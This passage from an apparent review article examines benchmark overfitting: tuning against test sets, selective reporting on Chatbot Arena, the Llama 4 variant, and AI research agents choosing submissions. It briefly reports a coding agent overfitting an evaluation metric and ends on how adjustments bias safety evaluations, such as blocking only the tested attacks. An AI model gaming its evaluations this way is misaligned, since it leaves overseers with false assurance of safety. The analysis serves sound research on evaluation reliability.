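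But Cutout improved the same model by about 1.5 points on the new pictures, and it helped a different design on both tests. Its developers had a general reason to expect it to work, because hiding part of a picture forces a model to use the rest. This may better explain why overfitting on image benchmarks has been mild. Researchers tried changes that were plausible before they saw a score, so even poorly measured gains were often real.

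Recht and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that standard training methods can produce only a limited range of models. The experiment by Bertran and colleagues supports this, since short descriptions were usually enough to rebuild systems that AI agents had developed conventionally. Both explanations are weaker if an agent tries thousands of arbitrary changes and keeps whatever raises the score.

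### Rankings and absolute scores

Hardt, who helped develop several of these theories, concludes that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models. His essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Absolute scores often change even between similar datasets, but popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

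His strongest example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that researchers built to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. If years of tuning had produced designs that merely suited the ImageNet test, their advantage should have shrunk or disappeared on such different data. But the researchers retrained every model, so the result supports the ranking of designs, not of particular trained models.

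Hardt does not expect language-model rankings to be as stable. Companies train on different data, so one model may have trained on much more material like the test than another. GSM1k shows the possible effect, since two models with the same GSM8k score could be eight points apart on its new problems. Many current benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, and Hardt notes that adding weak models to some of these benchmarks can change the order of the top models. This weakness differs from the one Allouah and Duchi exploited because it requires no adaptation to the test.

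Even a stable ranking doesn't show whether the best system is good enough. Suppose a buyer requires 80% accuracy. The leading ImageNet model in the 2019 study stayed near the top of the ranking, but its accuracy fell from 82.9% on the old test to 72.2% on the new one, below the buyer's requirement. According to the fitted line, a model would have needed about 90% on the old test to reach 80% on the new one.

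Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* compares these two uses to a compass, which helps developers find a direction, and a certificate, which tells others that a system is ready. Developers who misread a compass usually waste their own time, while much of the harm from a wrongly issued certificate falls on users. A company can run a small trial before it relies on a system, but regulators often need evidence before anyone uses it, and developers have an incentive to tune for whatever threshold the rules set.

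Correcting a score for overfitting would not be enough to justify basing a deployment decision on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a score supports such a decision only if it reflects the decision's consequences. They give the example of policymakers choosing between weather-forecasting models. The model with the lowest average error could still be the wrong choice if its mistakes fall on days when a bad forecast does the most damage.

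## Controlled experiments: tuning against the test

Competition records and replications only cover finished systems, so they can't show, for example, which ImageNet models researchers would have kept if the test had contained different pictures. An experiment can approximate this. Researchers train a set of candidates and pick the one with the best test score, then pick the one from the same set that did best on separate data. If they draw both sets of questions at random from one pool, neither is harder, and the difference between the two picks comes only from how the researchers chose.

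### Thirty settings, chosen twice

Fregonara and colleagues used this design for their 36,000 models. In each run they drew a training set at random from a pool of examples and split the leftover examples into two equal halves. One half was the test. The other was a validation set, the usual name for data that developers set aside to compare candidates. They trained a model with 30 random choices of settings, such as how strongly it adjusts at each training step, and calculated

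gap = test accuracy of the pick by test score − test accuracy of the pick by validation score

The gap can't be negative, because no candidate scores higher than the first pick on the test. The second pick was chosen without using the test, so its test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of its population score. Because the two halves are the same size, both picks have the same population score on average. The average gap therefore equals the average inflation in the first pick's test score.

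For each task, the table gives the lowest and highest average gap among the eight model designs, with each average taken over 30 runs. The last column shows how much a design's accuracy varied from run to run when selection was by validation score.

| Task | Test questions | Average gap, in points | Run-to-run standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 |
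| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 |
| MNIST-1D (digits turned into short signals) | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 |

These gaps are smaller than the simplest winner's-curse calculation predicts. The best of 30 equally good candidates with independent errors would score about 4.1 points too high on RTE and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but the average gaps were 1.8 and 0.12. The candidates all answered the same questions, and some were clearly better than others, which reduced the effect of luck. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both rules picked the same model.

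For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and task, the gap was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation, and Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the inflation is mild. That is fair for a single result. Averaging many runs reduces run-to-run noise, because noise lowers a score as often as it raises one, but it does not remove the gap, which always favours the developer who tuned on the test.

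This is why rankings hold when every developer tunes on the test but change when only one does. On RTE, the model RoBERTa led DeBERTa by 73.6% to 73.1% when the researchers chose both by validation score. Tuning only DeBERTa on the test raised it to 74.7%, which put it first. Tuning both put RoBERTa back in front with 74.9%. CIFAR-10 was the exception. Only one of its eight models overtook a rival when it alone was tuned on the test, because most of the models were too far apart for such small gains to change the order.

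The rankings that barely changed were averages over 30 random splits, while a real leaderboard has one test. Within single runs, switching every design from validation tuning to test tuning changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs, depending on the task. Chance had a larger effect, since two runs on different splits ordered 2.5 to 7.2 pairs differently even when every design was tuned on validation data.

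Because the search was random, the experiment measures only the effect of luck in a single choice among 30, not any inflation that builds up over rounds. Training the models directly on the test questions inflated accuracy far more, to between 98.9% and 100%. Test tuning closed at most a tenth of the gap to that level.

### Prompts and programs for language models

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built GSM1k, studied a similar choice for language models. They left each model unchanged and searched for better ways to use it, including new instructions, different worked examples and longer programs that call the model. They used random search and DSPy, a framework that writes and tests such variants automatically. The experiment covered eleven open-weight models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult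 multiple-choice exam. Each search had one of four limits on the amount of text it could process and ended with a shortlist of candidates.

The researchers then compared ways of reporting the result on a separate pool of questions. The simplest is to score the whole shortlist on that pool and report the winner. Their own method, SIREN, separates choosing from scoring:

1. Freeze the shortlist, so that no candidate can change.
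2. Split the question pool at random into two halves.
3. Use the scores on one half to give each candidate a weight, with more weight for better scores.
4. Take the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat with ten splits and average the results.

SIREN also gives a confidence interval that accounts for luck in both selection and scoring. Weights help because a rule that picks a single winner can flip between two nearly tied candidates when a few questions change. In simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time with a single winner near a tie, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with weights.

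On the maths questions, the winner's reported score averaged 3.06 points above the researchers' reference value after random search and 1.43 points above it after DSPy. On the law questions, the gaps were 1.90 and 1.01 points. These numbers overstate the winner's curse. The reference value is the expected score of SIREN's weighted rule, which weights all candidates almost equally under the experiment's settings. If two candidates score 30% and 40%, the better one gets a weight of only 52.5%. A winner that really is better than the rest of the shortlist therefore also appears inflated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the figures can include such differences between reporting rules.

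Another method in their comparison gives a cleaner estimate by picking a single winner on half of the questions, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over repeated splits.

| Subject and search | Winner scored on the same questions, points above reference | Winner scored on held-out questions, points above reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
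| Maths, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

So reusing the same questions added less than one point in each case. That is probably a slight overestimate, because candidates chosen using only half of the questions are slightly worse.

When tuning achieves little, even a small inflation can reverse a decision. GLM-4, one of the eleven models, scored 25.5% on maths with its default prompt. After one DSPy search, the winning prompt scored 25.7% on the questions used to select it, but winning prompts averaged 24.6% on held-out questions, which is below the default. Another model, Yi-1.5, scored 19.6% with its default prompt and 21.4% with the winner. Zhang and colleagues count this as a false gain because their weighted rule would give only 19.3%. But the held-out score was 21.1%, so someone who used only the best prompt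 would probably have gained.

### Searches that learn from earlier scores

Bayesian optimisation makes fuller use of feedback. After each trial, it updates a statistical model of which settings score well and uses that model to choose what to try next. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, 2024), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared it with random search on 64 datasets. Each search tried 250 combinations of a learning algorithm and its settings, and Schröder repeated every search 100 times. The validation sets had only 100 to 500 examples.

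On the 48 classification tasks, the model that random search chose scored on average 2.4 points higher on validation than on the test. For Bayesian optimisation, the difference was 3.2 points. Bayesian optimisation's validation scores were about one point higher than random search's, but its test scores were only 0.3 points higher. On an income-prediction dataset, test accuracy hardly improved after the first 100 trials, while the best validation score kept rising.

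Schröder also tested whether Bayesian optimisation proposed increasingly overfitted models as a search went on. By Schröder's count, it did so on 41 of the 48 classification tasks but only 3 of the 16 regression tasks, in which a model predicts a number. Schröder concludes that regression is largely immune to adaptive overfitting.

The conclusion about regression appears to come from a statistical error. The usual Bonferroni correction for multiple significance tests divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Schröder's thresholds instead match 0.05 raised to the power of that number, which for 29 tasks is about 2 × 10⁻³⁸. With the usual correction, the same results are significant on 47 of the 48 classification tasks and 14 of the 16 regression tasks. The effect is still weaker in regression, where the correlation between trial number and overfitting exceeds 0.1 on only one task,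 compared with 34 of the classification tasks.

Schröder found no sign that more classes reduced the overfitting, although in Feldman and colleagues' theory, more classes make a test harder to attack. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because extra classes protect a test less once a model can rule out most of the answers.

The thesis also tested two remedies. Ten-fold cross-validation gives a steadier score than a single validation set but takes ten times as much computation. It reduced the inflation on the income dataset, but Schröder still expects inflation of 1.0 to 1.5 points on similar tasks. The second remedy, building Thresholdout into Bayesian optimisation, cut overfitting by 12% but lowered test accuracy by 0.3 points, about as much as Bayesian optimisation had gained over random search.

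Inflated scores and a bad choice of configuration are separate problems. In Schröder's experiments, Bayesian optimisation produced more inflated scores but usually better models. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, use "overtuning" for cases where optimising noisy validation scores leads to a configuration that does worse on unseen data. They reanalysed large collections of tuning records. According to Bertran and colleagues' summary of the results, overtuning was common and usually mild, but the search sometimes ended with a configuration worse than the default.

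### AI research agents on MLE-bench

AI agents can now run the whole development process themselves, writing code, training models and deciding what to try next. MLE-bench tests this on past Kaggle competitions. An agent chooses its final submission by validation score. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) found that choosing by hidden test score instead would have raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

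Fregonara and colleagues used the same subtraction, but here it doesn't isolate inflation. Agents often build their own validation sets, which may be smaller than the test or differ from it. The gap therefore combines the luck of the submission that scored highest on the test with a real loss from choosing a worse submission. It also doesn't show whether the agent's validation score was too high.

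Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured the gap for five ways of organising the search. They gave the same language model 24 hours on each of 29 competitions. Each percentile below is the share of human entries that scored worse.

| How the agent searched | Percentile of its chosen submission | Percentile of its best submission | Gap |
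|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Always revise the latest attempt | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Always revise the best attempt so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Balance good attempts against less explored ones | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

Independent attempts had the largest gap, even though they use no feedback from earlier attempts. If adaptation to earlier scores had caused the gap, theirs should have been the smallest. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the scores were not comparable. Each independent attempt designed its own validation set, while a continuous session could reuse one set for everything. When candidates have separate validation sets, one can rank first because its questions are easier.

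The researchers tried to fix this by starting every attempt from a shared baseline with a fixed validation set. In 12-hour runs, the gap fell from 5.4 to 2.0 points. But the best submission also fell from the 68.0th percentile to the 63.3rd, and the chosen one fell from 62.6 to 61.2. The gap shrank mainly because the agents' best submissions got worse, so a small gap alone is not evidence of a better process. The experiment was too small to support firm conclusions about any of these changes.

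More candidates can also help little if the agent can't tell which are good. In another 12-hour test, running three agents side by side raised the best submission from the 63.2nd percentile to the 70.4th, but the submission the agents chose rose only from the 58.8th to the 59.8th.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) had already tested whether inconsistent scoring explained why earlier agents' test results stopped improving or got worse during long searches. Those agents had reported their own validation scores, and Toledo and colleagues had attributed the pattern to overfitting. For the new system, the researchers split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for the final choice. Agents saw their search scores but not the labels used to compute them.

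With self-reported scores, the system was at the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72. With the new procedure, it rose from the 71.8th percentile to the 76.0th. Choosing the final submission by search score worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, including lucky splits and bugs that produced perfect scores, caused the earlier decline, and that the agents had not memorised the data.

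Their results show that consistent scoring matters a great deal, but a win from a lucky split is still a case of the winner's curse. They also don't show that the search scores were accurate, because a search can pick good candidates even if its scores overstate how good all of them are. The comparison changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from hiding the answers and how much from using one fixed split.

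### Agents with less feedback, and with more

Bertran and colleagues found almost no inflation when their agents received exact scores for several hundred rounds. They then tried a stricter version of the Ladder, telling the agent only whether each new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, the final models did at least as well on held-out data as those from agents that saw exact scores. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. For developers who can work this way, hiding the exact score seems to reduce model performance very little, if at all.

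The large gaps that appeared when the agents had the validation examples themselves often came from training on those examples. That is contamination, so those gaps are weak evidence about developers who see only a score.

A coding agent overfitted much more severely in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which describes a search for a cheaper way to test agents that operate computers. The coding agent had to pick 32 of 107 tasks and predict a model's score on all 107 from its results on those 32. It had results from six models, and after each attempt it saw the average error from predicting each model's score with that model left out of the fitting. Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

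There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and the agent needed only one that happened to suit six models. The number of tasks made the dataset look larger than it was, since the agent had only six models to fit. The brain recordings on Kaggle had the same problem because they came from only seven people. Only one model was held out, so the exact held-out error means little, but its contrast with 0.01 is hard to explain except by overfitting to the other six.

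Choosing the system that scores highest on a test can make the final system worse, even without any rounds of feedback. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), language models developed methods for finding the short DNA patterns that certain proteins recognise. The researchers took solutions from single attempts, picked the one with the highest score on a small artificial test, and scored it on a larger benchmark based on real genomes. In one pool of solutions, drawing more candidates lowered the winner's score on the full benchmark, because a larger draw was more likely to include a faulty solution that did very well on the small test. In another pool without such solutions, drawing more candidates helped until the benefit levelled off. The two tests used different kinds of data, so distribution shift contributed to the result.

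### Test size, search strength and number of trials

The following experiments all compared the score that guided the choice with a score on separate data, so their results are roughly comparable.

| Experiment | How the search used earlier scores | Examples used for choosing | Candidates per search | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fregonara and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Not at all | 11,040 | 30 | 0.1–0.2 |
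| Fregonara and colleagues, RTE | Not at all | 509 | 30 | 1.3–2.8 |
| Schröder, random search | Not at all | 100–500 | 250 | 2.4 on average, up to 9.5 |
| Schröder, Bayesian optimisation | Modelled all earlier scores | 100–500 | 250 | 3.2 on average, up to 9.8 |
| Bertran and colleagues, one-bit feedback | Learned only whether each model was a new best | 5,000–50,000 | Up to 50 | 0.0–1.9 |
| *cua-speedrun* | Learned the exact error each time | 6 models | 34 | About 4 |

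Test size explains most of the pattern. Gaps reach several points when the winner is chosen using a few hundred examples or fewer, but stay below two points when it is chosen using thousands. The number of candidates matters less, since going from 30 to 250 equally good, independent candidates increases the expected boost from luck in the winner's score by only about 40%.

The experiments differ on how much inflation increases when a search learns from its own scores. Schröder found that this learning added about 0.8 points of inflation on average, while Bertran and colleagues' agents adapted for longer and showed almost none. Part of the explanation is that the agents had at least ten times as many validation examples. But when Schröder enlarged the validation sets on four datasets to as many as 10,000 examples, the extra inflation from Bayesian optimisation shrank more slowly than the inflation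 that random search also produced, so larger validation sets alone may not explain the agents' low inflation. The agents may also have tried more sensible changes than an automatic search does, but neither experiment separates these explanations.

Teams often improve language-model products by reading the questions their system got wrong, changing the prompt and running the same few hundred questions again. None of the experiments in the table covers this practice. The closest evidence comes from Hu and Tang's self-rewriting systems, which read some of their own mistakes in each round and whose final scores were inflated much more on 16 questions than on 256.

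## Public leaderboards: private trials and selective reporting

On a public leaderboard, outsiders usually see only the candidate that a company chose to show, whereas researchers running a controlled experiment know how many candidates they tried. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes. It started in 2023 as a university research project, and its operators later formed a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

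### From votes to ratings

A user types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or for a tie. Models meet different opponents, so their plain win rates aren't comparable. The leaderboard therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players from pairwise games. Each model i has a strength β_i, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The operator finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a more readable scale:

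Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the decisive votes between them, while a 17-point lead should win about 52%. Against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a model's rating after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, which is 6.3 for 3,000 votes and 11 for 1,000.

Chatbot Arena differs from the usual reused test because its users keep writing new prompts. According to LMArena, around 70% of each month's prompts are new, so developers can't prepare for them however many variants they test. They can still pick the variant with the luckiest score without knowing any of the prompts, and they can learn what kind of answer users like.

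### Twenty-seven codenames

Companies can enter unreleased models under codenames. The operator collects votes, privately gives the company the result and takes the model down. It publishes scores only for models the public can use. A company can therefore test ten variants and release the highest-scoring one, and the other nine never appear on the leaderboard.

The main study of this practice is *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025). Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They contacted the operators in November 2024 because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few votes, and learned in the discussions that some companies were privately testing several variants.

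Their records cover about two million votes and 243 public models from 42 providers. The operator removes private models from its public data, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the website between January and March 2025. In most of these battles, the researchers asked both models for their name and who had trained them, and they identified 64 private models this way. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43.

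A model's answer about its own origin is imperfect evidence. LMArena's experimental routers, which pass prompts to other models, identified themselves as products of OpenAI or Google. For seven of Meta's 27 codenames, the attribution rests on four answers or fewer. Different codenames can also belong to the same model, as when Cohere entered two identical copies of a model under different codenames. The count is good evidence that Meta tested many variants, but it doesn't show that it released the best of 27 candidates for a single product.

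### How much of the gain is luck?

Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests several variants with an average score of 1200 and publishes only the highest score. With 20 variants, the published score was about 50 points above the average. (A summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants.)

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena, criticises an earlier version of this simulation, which had put the gain at 100 points for 20 variants. That version drew scores from a bell curve, so the result depended entirely on the width the researchers chose. The company's public reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

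The revised paper simulates votes and fits Bradley–Terry ratings to them, but the simulation still requires an assumption about how much the variants differ. According to an appendix, with 3,000 votes per variant, the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 18 points. If the variants' true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best would gain about 56.

Both of those figures approximate the expected maximum of N draws as √(2 ln N), which is too high for 50 variants (2.80 standard deviations instead of 2.25). The table below uses the exact value and divides the winner's lead into real difference and luck with the formula that Hu and Tang applied to self-improving systems.

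| Votes per variant | Standard deviation of true ratings | Lead of the best of 50 over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 47 | 43 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 51 | 39 | 12 |

So the two sides were mostly measuring different things. LMArena's 11 points are an estimate of luck alone, close to the 14 in the first row. The larger figures from Singh and colleagues consist mainly of real differences in how much users like the variants. The operator argues in its note that finding the better variant is part of what a benchmark is for. That is right for the released model's own score, because only the luck makes that score wrong.

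The objection is stronger, though, when the ranking is used to compare companies, because a company that enters one model is competing with the best of another company's 27. In a second simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family had several private attempts.

The size of this advantage in practice depends on how much real variants differ in score. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points. Only Arena and the companies have the data to check that figure.

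LMArena also argues that any luck disappears as new votes come in. This is true in the long run, but the luck can fade slowly if the old votes stay in the calculation. Suppose luck had added 14 points to the winning variant's rating after 3,000 votes. After another 2,000 votes, more than 8 of those points would remain. Recomputing the rating from the new votes alone would remove the bias at once.

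### The same model, entered twice

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operator that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlap and that the paper had left them out. The revised paper includes them, at roughly ±20 points. If these are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. LMArena is right that the result reveals no fault in the ratings, but this doesn't answer the paper's argument that a company allowed to publish the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise. With only two copies, the expected gain is about six points.

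The researchers then entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which did well in internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of it is probably real. However, the paper describes the two scores as the "extreme ends" of what the variants obtained, and comparing extremes makes a large gap more likely. One pair of variants is also very little evidence of how much Meta's or Google's variants differed.

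### Was private testing open to everyone?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* calls private testing an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Cohere entered at least four of those models for this study and, according to the paper, had never tested privately before.

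In the same reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly in a future version of its policy that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules did not make this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs during the three months in which they collected data. The evidence supports a complaint that some developers knew about the option and others didn't, but it doesn't show that LMArena refused anyone who asked.

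Private testing was also common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, which marks the project's second anniversary, reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

### Who gets the users' prompts

A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt that Arena users send to that model. If another firm hosts the model, the developer can request only 20% of the data. Developers that enter more variants, or whose models appear more often, therefore collect more data about what users ask.

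Singh and colleagues used each provider's share of the battles to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that all 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download under some restrictions, had together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models 8.9%.

LMArena disputed the last figure, saying that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity and that the paper had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The disagreement is mainly about which models count as open. Adding the paper's two groups of open models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The concentration at the top doesn't depend on which definition is used.

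The paper also compares how often models appeared in battles. One Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of battles on their busiest days in the sample. The highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. These maximums are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest of many daily samples of about 150 battles, and companies with more models had more chances of an unusually high day. But luck can't explain a tenfold difference. LMArena doesn't deny the difference and says it shows new and highly rated models more often so that users get better answers and ratings settle sooner.

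### Learning what voters like

To measure how useful this data is, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model. All three received the same amount of training and differed only in the share of training data that came from Arena battles. The researchers tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

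| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena correctly objected that the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard is a static test scored by an AI judge instead of human votes. But the paper also reports a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that training on Arena data would help on Chatbot Arena too. How many rating points it would add is unknown.

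This gain differs from the gain from picking a lucky variant because it raises the population score, as other training for a test's format does. A model that has learned to write answers Arena users prefer will keep winning when new users vote on new prompts. The MMLU results suggest that the model's general ability did not improve.

Memorising prompts probably plays a smaller part. About 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. Most prompts were new, as LMArena says, but a preference for a certain length or tone can carry over to all of them.

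LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, doesn't consider this a fault. It writes that when testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is true for a company that wants a pleasant chatbot, but a buyer who needs correct legal summaries may not share the preferences of Arena's voters.

### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, Meta released a Llama 4 Maverick model for download that differed from the variant it had tuned for voters on LMArena. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised Maverick as offering the best performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Arena scores are often called Elo, after an older rating system.) The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that this score placed second.

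Meta had disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental version. But it used the score to promote Maverick, and the post does not explain how the two versions differed. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said Meta's reading of the rules did not match what LMArena expected from providers.

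The operator then published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles. The variant's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The operator also tested the downloadable model, which lost to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AiNews.

Only a test of the released model could show the difference in score between it and the experimental variant. Users really did like the variant, so more votes would have confirmed its high score, even though they couldn't download it. Luck in choosing among 27 variants can't account for much of the difference, since the best of 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each would gain only about 13 points.

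Meta's vice-president for generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Both statements can be true, because a company can keep benchmark questions out of its training data and still mislead readers by presenting the best results of several models as if they came from one.

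### What the leaderboard changed

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. Arena has adopted one, but its rules on private testing have changed little. The table compares the recommendations with Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and the later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
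|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Providers get private results and may withdraw an unreleased model. Once a public model's test begins, the provider can't stop it. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Providers may test multiple variants, subject to the system's capacity. |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | There is no such quota. |
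| Choose pairs of models so that votes reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience. |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list. |

The list of retired models addresses a complaint in the paper, which found that 205 public models hardly appeared in battles any more, while the operator's code listed only 47 as retired.

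Arena also made two changes that address these problems. Since September 2025, it has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. The label warns readers that the score may partly reflect luck, although the policy does not specify how many votes are enough or whether Arena discards the earlier ones. The second change applies to models that get a score before their public release. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and if they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This directly addresses the Llama 4 problem and is probably the more useful of the two changes.

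Arena's rules guarantee that at least 20% of battles involve only public models, so up to 80% could still include an unreleased one. Arena also continues to share conversations with the companies that test unreleased models, to help improve those models. Under both policies, developers who run many private tests keep the advantages that Singh and colleagues criticised.

### Launch scores in 2026

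By 2026, Arena disclosed more about how it ran each model. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* often lists the reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model works before it answers, and sometimes the harness, the software around the model. In July 2026, the coding leaderboard gained an entry for GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex harness and later one without that label. Readers can compare the two to judge whether the score depends on the harness as well as the model.

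The settings also vary between leaderboards. Within three weeks, Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on the web-development leaderboard at maximum effort, the text leaderboard at high effort and the search leaderboard at medium effort. The labels distinguish these three configurations, which a reader could otherwise mistake for one, but the log doesn't record who chose the settings or whether anyone had tried others first.

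Arena sometimes recalculates a model's scores after launch. In May 2026 it updated the score of OpenAI's image model GPT Image 2 to reflect Arena's full user base. In July it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to use only votes from 1 July onwards, about three weeks after the model first appeared. The log doesn't include the size of either change or the reason for the Claude Fable 5 update. These updates show that Arena can recalculate a rating from selected votes, but they aren't evidence that the original scores were inflated.

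Successive public versions are easier to count. The log lists five versions of an experimental Amazon chat model, dated between October 2025 and March 2026. These entries show that Amazon kept revising the model, but not how many other versions it tried between those dates.

That number is the main thing missing from the public record. A model's first rating and its confidence interval look the same whether the company tested one variant or published the highest-scoring of 27. Outsiders know even less about the ordinary benchmarks in a launch announcement, because a company can run those on its own computers without even a codename becoming public. Meta's Llama 4 post, for instance, doesn't give the number of variants or test runs behind its results.

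Scoring a model again on fresh data can reveal inflation without that count. Arena could publish each released model's pre-release rating next to one based only on votes cast after release. The average drop across many models would show how much private testing raises ratings through luck, provided that the models, settings and users stayed comparable. The comparison would not show how far companies had tuned their models to voters' tastes, because that advantage would appear in both ratings.

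## Safety evaluations: testing again after a fix

When developers adjust a model between rounds of safety testing, the model is likely to end up looking safer than it is. A company wants a high score on a public leaderboard but a low one in most safety evaluations, because frequent dangerous answers or successful attacks can delay a release or force the company to restrict who may use the model.

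### Which way the bias runs

Some safety evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Others test safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Behavioural tests examine what the model does on its own initiative, for instance whether it deceives its users. Adjustments can bias each kind of test in either direction, depending on who makes them.

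| Kind of test | Reassuring result | Makes the model look too safe | Makes the model look too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | The model solves few tasks | The developer tries several harnesses and reports the lowest score | Testers try several harnesses on the same tasks and report the highest score |
| Safeguards | Few attacks succeed | The developer blocks the attacks in the test | Attackers practise on the scenarios that count towards the score |
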